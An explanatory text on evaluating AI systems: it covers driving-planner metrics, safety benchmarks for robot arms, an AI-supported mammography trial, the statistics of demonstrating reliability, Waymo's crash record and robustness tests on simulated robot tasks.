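Developers face a similar choice when they test planners. In an *open-loop test*, the planner proposes a path from recorded sensor data, but its proposal doesn't change the rest of the recording. The traditional score is the average distance between the proposed path and the human driver's. A planner therefore scores well if its path stays within 30 centimetres of the human's but clips a cyclist, and badly if it sensibly passes a parked van a little later than the human did.

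Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe an earlier result in which a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best published planners on this kind of score. A car's motion usually changes little from one moment to the next, so a planner can predict its path well from that motion alone.

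Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for planners that other teams had tested both on distance from the human's path and in closed-loop driving. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA on which other road users react to the car. The researchers compared the two sets of scores using rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Since a smaller distance is supposed to be better, a useful distance score would have a correlation close to −1 with the closed-loop driving score. The paper reports −0.36 across seven planners, but recalculating from the seven pairs of results it prints gives about −0.14. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

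A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, still uses recorded traffic but scores a four-second path by rules instead of by its resemblance to the human's path:

score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 *TTC* + 2 *C* + 5 *EP*) / 12

*NC* measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, *DAC* whether it stays on the drivable area, *TTC* whether it leaves enough time before a possible collision, *C* comfort and *EP* progress. Because *NC* and *DAC* multiply everything else, a planner can't make up for a crash by driving smoothly. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between this score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90.

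The order still changed in places. SafeDrive, which scored best of the eight planners on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, came third in NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving. Their data don't fit this explanation very well, because SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the planners that overtook it in the ranking, and the version of the closed-loop score used in this comparison reports slow driving separately. Chance may also have played a part, since the same planner's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

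Taken alone, the collision part of the NAVSIM score had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving, while progress had 0.83. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little variation to correlate, and the closed-loop driving score itself rewards finishing the route. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. Developers interested in crashes should compare collision counts directly.

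These samples are very small. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1, and the one for −0.36 runs from about −0.9 to 0.5. The planners also differ in their sensors, training data and size, any of which could explain the results. We can be fairly confident that the rule-based score predicts closed-loop driving to some extent. The evidence that distance from the human's path is useless as a predictor is weaker, although it agrees with earlier studies. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also regards distance scores alone as limited evidence of safe driving.

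Open-loop scores do work well for comparing models of the same design. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo that compared such models after training them with different amounts of data and computing power. As open-loop error fell, closed-loop failures fell along a predictable curve. A company improving its own model can therefore learn a lot from recorded drives, even though ranking different companies' models on the same drives may mislead.

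All the closed-loop results here for separate detectors and planners come from simulation. They show how well one kind of test predicts another, but none of these studies compared either kind with crashes on real roads. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, for example, a planner that cuts in sharply will look safer than it is.

### Robots that finish the task unsafely

Researchers who build robot arms usually run closed-loop tests, mostly in simulation, but the standard tests measure only whether the robot finished the task.

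*SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a score misses. A robot has to move a coffee can to a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. If the robot simply picks up the can, the bottle falls, but the run still counts as a success. To complete the task safely, the robot has to move the bottle first. The paper applies the idea of safe success to single runs. A successful run is a *safe success* if it breaks no safety requirement and an *unsafe success* if it breaks at least one. The usual success rate is the sum of the two rates.

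The researchers built 97 simulated tasks of three kinds. In some, like the one with the bottle, the danger is present before the robot starts. In others it arises during the movement, as when the arm carries a dumbbell over a pair of glasses. In the rest it appears at the end, as when an orange rolls off the plate or a bottle stands too close to the edge of a shelf. Because of this last kind, the simulation continues for five seconds after the robot finishes. The researchers tested four policies, including vision-language-action models, with 30 runs per task.

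The policies completed the task in 33.74% of all runs, safely in 9.84% and unsafely in 23.90%, so 70.84% of the successful runs broke a safety requirement. That share was about 87% when the danger was present from the start, 84% when it appeared at the end and 51% when it arose during the movement. People who watched videos of 240 runs without knowing the software's verdicts mostly agreed with those verdicts. About 96% of the runs that the software had marked unsafe also looked unsafe to the viewers.

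A violation rate alone can mislead as much as a success rate. GR00T N1.7, one of the four policies, left the fewest dangerous situations at the end of a task, but it completed only about 11% of its tasks, so it often never put the object down. Luo and colleagues therefore use safe success as their main measure.

### Asking the robot to be careful

Luo and colleagues found that verbal safety instructions barely helped these policies and sometimes made them perform worse. Adding a sentence telling the robot to complete the task safely and avoid unnecessary hazards raised safe success only from 9.84% to 10.11%. When they described the specific danger, for example by telling the robot not to move the can until it had safely moved the bottle, overall success fell to 22.02% and safe success to 5.91%. Of the successful runs, 73% were still unsafe.

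Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, found a similar effect in one version of GR00T. Adding a short safety instruction cut its success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%, and a long list of precautions cut it to 6.9%. The share of runs with a violation fell much less, from 71.8% to 69.4% and then 65.1%. They call this test exploratory and suspect that the effect depends on how well the wording fits the policy's training. Developers usually train such policies on short commands, so a paragraph of warnings may do more to confuse a policy than to inform it.

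Training on safety looks more promising. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, to train a policy to prefer the safe run. With 607 pairs, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The test covered one policy and one set of tabletop tasks.

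### Why the benchmarks report different rates

SafeManip and SafeVLA-Bench both add safety checks to existing simulated tasks from two popular collections, LIBERO (fairly simple tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks). Both papers report lower violation rates than SafeStage, and their rates differ from each other.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as a violation | Runs with a violation |
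|---|---|---|---|
| SafeStage | 97 new tasks, each built around a hazard | Breaking the safety requirement for that hazard | 70% |
| SafeVLA-Bench, tabletop | Existing LIBERO tasks | Too much force, tilt, slipping or movement of other objects, among others | 18–28% for policies with over 90% success |
| SafeVLA-Bench, kitchen | 18 existing types of RoboCasa365 task | The same | 47–59% |
| SafeManip, tabletop | 40 existing LIBERO tasks | Breaking rules about contact, order and timing | 3–27% |
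| SafeManip, kitchen | 50 existing RoboCasa365 tasks | The same | 29–42% |

The choice of tasks explains much of the gap. Luo and colleagues put a hazard in every scene and designed each task so that the most direct way to finish it was unsafe. Their 70% therefore describes how these policies handle such situations, which a robot would meet less often in an ordinary kitchen.

The rules also differ. SafeVLA-Bench sets physical limits, such as 200 newtons of contact force, a 15-degree tilt of the object in the gripper, and 5 millimetres of movement for objects the robot should leave alone. SafeManip checks sequences of events. For example, a robot that has touched raw meat must not touch a clean bowl before a cleaning step. A robot also must not let go of a plate until the plate is fully inside the cabinet. The same run could pass one set of rules and fail the other.

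Some violations reflect how the limits were set more than any real danger. For example, nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres can count as a violation but is harmless. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke one of SafeVLA-Bench's rules, so the task or the rule may need changing. When Fan and colleagues moved the thresholds moderately, the absolute rates changed, but the ranking of the policies stayed largely the same. The benchmarks are therefore better for comparing policies than for estimating how often a robot would cause damage. None of the rates is a probability of injury, and SafeVLA-Bench's scenes contain no people.

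The benchmarks also help show when the ordinary success rate is a good enough guide to safety. On SafeManip's tabletop tasks, policies with higher success rates broke safety rules less often when those rules applied, with a correlation of −0.99. This relationship disappeared in the kitchens. Five kitchen policies are too few for Huang and colleagues to establish that more capable ones are less safe, but Fan and colleagues found no sign that they are safer. Across five kitchen policies in their study, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed close to 50%. Success is still some indication of safety, because 22% of successful runs broke a rule, compared with 58% of failed runs.

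There is little evidence from real robots. Fan and colleagues filmed a small robot arm and found that 4 of its 26 successful runs were unsafe. This confirms that a robot can succeed at a task unsafely outside simulation, but estimating how often that happens reliably would take far more trials. Simulators also handle brief impacts poorly, and most of the excessive forces in SafeVLA-Bench lasted only a few simulation steps.

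Unsafe success also occurs outside robotics. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on websites, phones and simulated robots, using 1,312 tasks with built-in risks. Even the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks safely, and in the worst case 41% of tasks ended in unsafe success.

### From reading old scans to helping patients

Medical AI has its own version of the open-loop test, in which researchers run the software on old scans with known diagnoses and count the correct answers. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues used mammograms from 429 Swedish women who were later diagnosed with *interval cancer*, which is breast cancer that was missed or not yet visible at one screening and is found before the next. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10,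 and two radiologists judged whether the software had marked the right place.

A study like this can show that software can find cancers that people overlooked, but not whether radiologists would have believed the software, whether they would have become less careful with scans it rated as low risk, or whether the women would have been better off. To find out, researchers have to let the software affect patients' care and compare those patients with similar ones who had ordinary care.

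*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports results from a randomised trial called MASAI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial assigned 52,872 women to this standard reading and 53,043 to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. The trial therefore tested a way of organising the work in which people still read every scan.

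The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The trial set out to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin, and it succeeded. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, as an expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, so it may be due to chance.

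*Sensitivity*, the medical term for recall, was significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). With AI, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) gives the reported 80.5%. If the interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

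Finding more cancers helps patients only if those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. Some breast cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and treating them harms the patient. The expert panel is optimistic that the additional detections bring a real benefit, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. According to ecancer, the women screened with AI were also less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years. The results don't include deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to compare.

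Even with these limits, the trial gives a hospital far better grounds for using the software than a test on old scans could. It measured missed cancers, false alarms and workload together, with radiologists who knew their decisions would affect real women. Few of the car and robot studies provide evidence nearly this strong. Conventional measures such as sensitivity and specificity remained useful when the researchers measured them in actual screening and followed the women afterwards. Averages can still hide errors that fall mainly on one group, as they have with pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin.

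Software changes faster than it can be tested in trials. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography program on past screenings in Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A test set containing only cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement, even though the newer version was no better at identifying interval cancers. The Swedish trial used version 1.7, the same version number as the older program in this comparison, so a clinic that installs the newer one can't assume that the trial's results apply to it.

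## Reliability and how much testing it takes to show it

Accuracy is the share of cases a machine gets right, regardless of how many cases there are. Reliability is continuity of correct service, so it also depends on how much work the machine does. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time, which would be a technical feat. At 10,000 movements a day, it would make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a year, it would have to get about 99.99997% of its movements right.

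Mistakes also add up within a single task. Suppose the hospital delivery robot makes 50 movements to bring medicine to a ward. If each movement goes right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 61% of its deliveries (0.99⁵⁰) will be free of mistakes.

A few hundred test cases are enough to roughly check an accuracy of 99%. A failure rate of one in several million is much harder to check, because the tester may never see a failure.

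### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a robot completes *n* test runs without a failure, and *p* is its unknown probability of failing in any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A robot with a fairly high *p* can still get lucky, so testers usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

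Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. For a robot that finishes 500 benchmark runs without a failure, the limit is 0.6%. At that rate, a hospital whose robots make 200 trips a day could still have more than one failure a day. A medical trial in which none of 300 patients has a serious complication only rules out complication rates above about 1%.

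A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A robot with one failure in 500 runs may therefore have a true failure rate as high as 0.95%, and would need about 290 more runs without a failure to bring the limit back down to 0.6%.

### The 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting *p* to this rate and solving for *n* gives about 275 million miles, which is how far a company's cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

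Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths (77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles), so a fleet needs fewer miles to measure them.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet's rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event happens in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
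| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The fleet's rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They are so long because a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers has nearly the same death rate, and it takes many deaths to tell the two rates apart. A much safer fleet needs fewer miles. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give the company an 87% chance of showing the fleet was safer.

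Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove self-driving cars safe by test driving them before release. Waymo has since driven nearly 275 million miles without a human at the wheel, but mostly while running a taxi service, so the conclusion still holds.

### When errors come together

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but a detector's misses in consecutive images usually aren't. Two detectors could each find people in 99.9% of video frames. If the first misses frames at random, it will practically never miss the same person ten frames in a row. The second could miss one person in 1,000 in every frame that person appears in, perhaps because the linen they are carrying half hides them. A robot that uses the second detector and passes 2,000 people a day will never see about two of them.

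Correlated errors also make a test less informative. If a detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent frames, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.03% on its error rate. But if the frames show only 100 people, and the detector tends to see or miss each person consistently, the tester has only 100 independent cases and the limit is 3%. The 500 clean benchmark runs have the same weakness if they are ten tasks run 50 times each, because they give little idea of how the robot would do on an eleventh task.

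This problem is larger for a fleet of cars, since every car normally runs the same software. Ten million miles driven in sunshine provide very little evidence about how the cars will handle their first snowfall, when they could all start making the same mistake at once.

### Ways to need fewer miles

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies as supplements to test driving. Developers can also count near misses. These methods all reduce the test miles a company must drive, but each adds an assumption.

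A company can simulate billions of miles of driving without endangering anyone. But it has to assume that the simulated sensors, roads and people behave like real ones, and simulating more miles doesn't make that assumption more likely to be true. There is still little evidence that simulator scores predict real driving.

Scenario tests require fewer miles because they skip the uneventful ones. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a set of human crashes leaves out those that only a self-driving car would cause, such as when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

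Near misses, such as hard braking or a gap of less than a second, happen far more often than crashes, and minor crashes happen far more often than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep crashes from becoming fatal. By this measure, about a million miles might be enough. Thomas (2016) added, in a reply with the same title, that the cars would have to drive in the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and meet each condition as often.

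Counting minor events also assumes a steady ratio between minor events and deaths, and there is some evidence against this. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of American driverless cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. The result for turning crashes is less certain, because an AI model sorted the crash descriptions and Jang could not measure its accuracy on that type. If the mix of crashes differs, the number of deaths per crash may differ too.

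*Staged deployment* means starting with a few cars in easy conditions and expanding as the safety record grows. After a million miles without a death, the rule of three allows a death rate up to 275 times that of human drivers. But even a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause only about 0.1 deaths per million miles on average. Starting slowly therefore limits the harm an unsafe fleet can do before there is enough data to detect the problem. Waymo expanded this way, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024.

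The company has to assume that its early miles are a good guide to later ones, including miles driven in new places and after software updates. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argues that releasing cars earlier might help them improve faster and save more lives overall than waiting, although a backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

### Waymo's crash record

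The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

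Waymo compares its crash count with the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash of a given severity, regardless of who was at fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | −99% to −85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | −85% to −77% |
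| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | −85% to −79% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, a standard method for counts of rare events. They treat the human rate as known, which is reasonable as far as chance is concerned because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. But the intervals don't account for a badly chosen baseline or for several crashes with a common cause.

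The count of serious crashes may still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. Even if the count doubled to 6, it would be 90% below the human figure.

The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | −96% |
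| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | −82% |
| Following an earlier crash | 23 | 55 | −59% |
| Front to rear | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang found that in fairly severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies combined hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Jang points out that abrupt braking could produce the same ratio, because the cars would get hit more often.

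The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has published evidence against that explanation. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger report that, per mile, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

Teoh and colleagues also independently compared overall crash rates. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers never would, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. About 22% of the crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. The 95% interval for that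 reduction, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 60% to 76%.

The results by city are less consistent. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The IIHS study also relied on Waymo's own mileage data and on judgment, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash or settle it by discussion.

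### Is the human baseline fair?

In January 2026, before the IIHS study, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that the question was still open. Most objections to Waymo's figures concern the human baseline. That baseline would have to be about 5.6 times too high for the difference in injury crashes to disappear, so it helps to estimate how much each objection could change it.

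One objection is that the average human driver sets too low a standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. Drunk, tired and distracted drivers probably have too small an effect to explain the results. Kalra and Paddock put alcohol at 41% of fatal crashes, distraction at 10% and fatigue at 2.5%, so excluding these crashes would roughly halve the total.

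Comparing Waymo's cars only with newer human-driven cars changes the result even less. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. A comparison with professional taxi drivers might be more demanding, but Waymo says there is no suitable public data.

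Empty cars are a more serious problem, because robotaxis often drive without passengers and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Among the fairly severe driverless crashes that Jang examined, someone was hurt in 28% overall and in 44% when the car had people in it, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion as the increase from 28% to 44%, there would be about 285 of them, still 72% fewer than the human figure. This is a rough estimate, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by just as much as injury crashes.

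Another objection is that Waymo raises the human baseline to account for unreported crashes. It assumes that the police don't hear about 32% of human injury crashes, a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities. Without this correction, the expected number of human injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Accounting for the empty cars as well would lower the reduction to about 59%.

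A poorly chosen baseline can also make the robotaxis look worse than they are. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's crash rate includes every fleet vehicle that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Kalra and Paddock used the rate of crashes instead, which set a stricter standard than human drivers meet.

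Location matters even more. Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. The company gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison also leaves out freeways and snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

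### Deaths and small samples

On ordinary streets in these cities, Waymo's cars very probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, including fewer serious ones. There isn't enough data to say the same about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the 95% standard. (The rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and a higher rate would lower the number of miles needed.)

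The incident-tracking website Humanoid Liability lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved an empty Waymo. Even if that was the only fatal crash, and regardless of who caused it, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to meet the standard at the 1.09 rate. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but only if the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for robotaxis and human drivers.

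Results for single cities can have the same weakness. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no such crashes about 15% of the time. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because those companies publish little or no mileage data.

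## Robustness to changes in the place, the sensors and the machine

Waymo's crash record doesn't cover driving in snow, which would be a *distribution shift* for its cars. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. Robustness tests measure how well a system works despite such differences.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that a robustness claim has to name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the pass mark and the conditions. Suppose the hospital robot's person detector is 95% accurate on clean images and 91% accurate after a tester adds a set amount of random noise. If the pass mark is 90%, the detector passes for that amount of noise. The result doesn't show that it would pass on blurred or foggy images.

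This kind of test works because the right answer stays the same. An image of a person still shows a person after the tester darkens it. But the correct movement for a robot can change. If someone moves a cup 10 centimetres to the left, a robot arm has to reach 10 centimetres further left, and a policy whose output doesn't change will miss. The correct movement can also change when the image doesn't, for example when the robot is carrying a heavier load. So testers of physical machines have to check whether the machine still achieves the same result, such as picking up the cup.

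### What can change around a robot and inside it

| What changes | Example on the delivery robot | Does it show in the camera image? |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | The corridor lights dim at night | Yes |
| Camera mounting | A knock twists the camera | Yes |
| Calibration | The software has the wrong wheel size after a repair | No |
| Friction | A cleaner has just mopped the floor | Sometimes |
| Load | The cabinet is full of fluid bags | No |
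| Wear | The brakes grip less than they used to | No |
| Control rate | A busy processor sends fewer commands per second | No |
| People nearby | Visitors learn that the robot gives way and step in front of it | Only once they move |

If a robot's camera twists sideways by 2 degrees and the software doesn't correct for it, a person 5 metres away will seem to be about 17 centimetres (5 × tan 2°) from where they really are, and the robot might clip their elbow when it tries to pass. People can also interfere with sensors on purpose, and a robot that copes with accidental changes won't necessarily cope with deliberate ones.

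### Policies that memorise the test

Most of the detailed evidence comes from simulated robot arms, especially from variations on LIBERO, a collection of tabletop tasks. The best open policies complete 93% to 98% of runs on the standard version of LIBERO.

That score is less impressive than it looks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from differences in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see, so a policy can do well by memorising movements. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that a very small model with no language encoder scored at or near the best published results.

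Zhou and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models after changing the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks or the surroundings. Two of the models, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and the third, π0.5, failed beyond about 0.4. The arm often reached for the place where the object used to be. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot grasped at the air, and when they put a tin of soup there instead, it picked up the soup.

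Instructions often had little effect. Zhou and colleagues replaced one with "fdsgfdsgsd" and the robot carried out the original task anyway. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a blank instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks and fell substantially only on the longest ones. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, because the robot tended to fetch the original object.

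The words of an instruction do influence what these policies make a robot do, but not reliably through their meaning. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the original instruction but added a distracting clause, and OpenVLA-OFT lost more than 99% of its successes. This is a safety problem as well as a performance problem, because people may expect to redirect a robot by telling it to do something else.

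### Which changes do the most damage

LIBERO-Plus varies seven factors: the camera view, the arm's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of objects. Fei and colleagues tested ten models and found that new backgrounds and lighting usually lowered success rates less than changes in geometry did. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of runs on the original tasks, 92.4% with new backgrounds and 85.8% with new lighting, but only 59.7% with new camera views and 37.2% with new starting positions. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% with new camera views and 6.6% with new starting positions.

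Some of the changes that the paper calls modest moved the camera up to 75 degrees around the scene or doubled its distance. Hospital staff would probably notice if a camera had moved that far.

Many of the policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which sees the object from close up, and this second camera helped a lot. When the researchers blacked out only the main camera, three policies still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero.

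Changes can also occur together, and the evidence on their combined effect is mixed. Suppose one change leaves 80% of the successes and another leaves 70%. If their effects are independent, both together should leave 56%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that the results were consistently worse than independence would predict, but an earlier study of real robots found that most pairs of factors did not compound.

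### Faults the camera can't see

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the robot's hardware and set-up and keeps the tasks the same. It varies 11 factors at five levels of severity and tests nine models over 881,500 simulated episodes. For the eight models that covered every task, the average success rate was 93.2% with the normal set-up and fell to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest.

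Some of these faults change what the camera sees, and others change only how the robot moves or what it reports about its own position. The distinction matters for training. Fei and colleagues had trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated runs with varied scenes and camera views. Cui and colleagues compared it with the ordinary version:

| Fault, averaged over five severities | Ordinary training | Training on varied scenes |
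|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Main camera moved | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Main camera twisted | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrist camera moved | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Movements rotated by a calibration error | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands sent at the wrong rate | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The extra training included changes to the main camera, and it helped with those but barely helped with other kinds of change. A developer who tested only camera changes would have concluded that the second policy was much more robust in general.

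The design of the policy can help where visual training doesn't. Most of these policies output a movement relative to the gripper's current position. If a calibration error rotates every movement by 10 degrees, a 10-centimetre movement ends about 1.7 centimetres off target, and such errors can accumulate. The model X-VLA instead outputs the position the gripper should reach, so each new command can correct the remaining error. It succeeded in 96.8% of runs with calibration errors, compared with 97.6% without them, but in only 29.5% of runs when the main camera was moved.

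Changing the control rate caused some of the worst failures. These policies learned to send 20 commands per second, and at that rate the arm completes only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives. At 5 commands per second it completes about 64%, so it overshoots, and the average success rate fell to 15.3%. In a smaller follow-up, Cui and colleagues made OpenVLA-OFT look at the scene again after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of commands. At the slow rate, this raised its success from about 10% to 80% of its normal level. Changing the software around a model can therefore fix some failures that look like weaknesses of the model itself.

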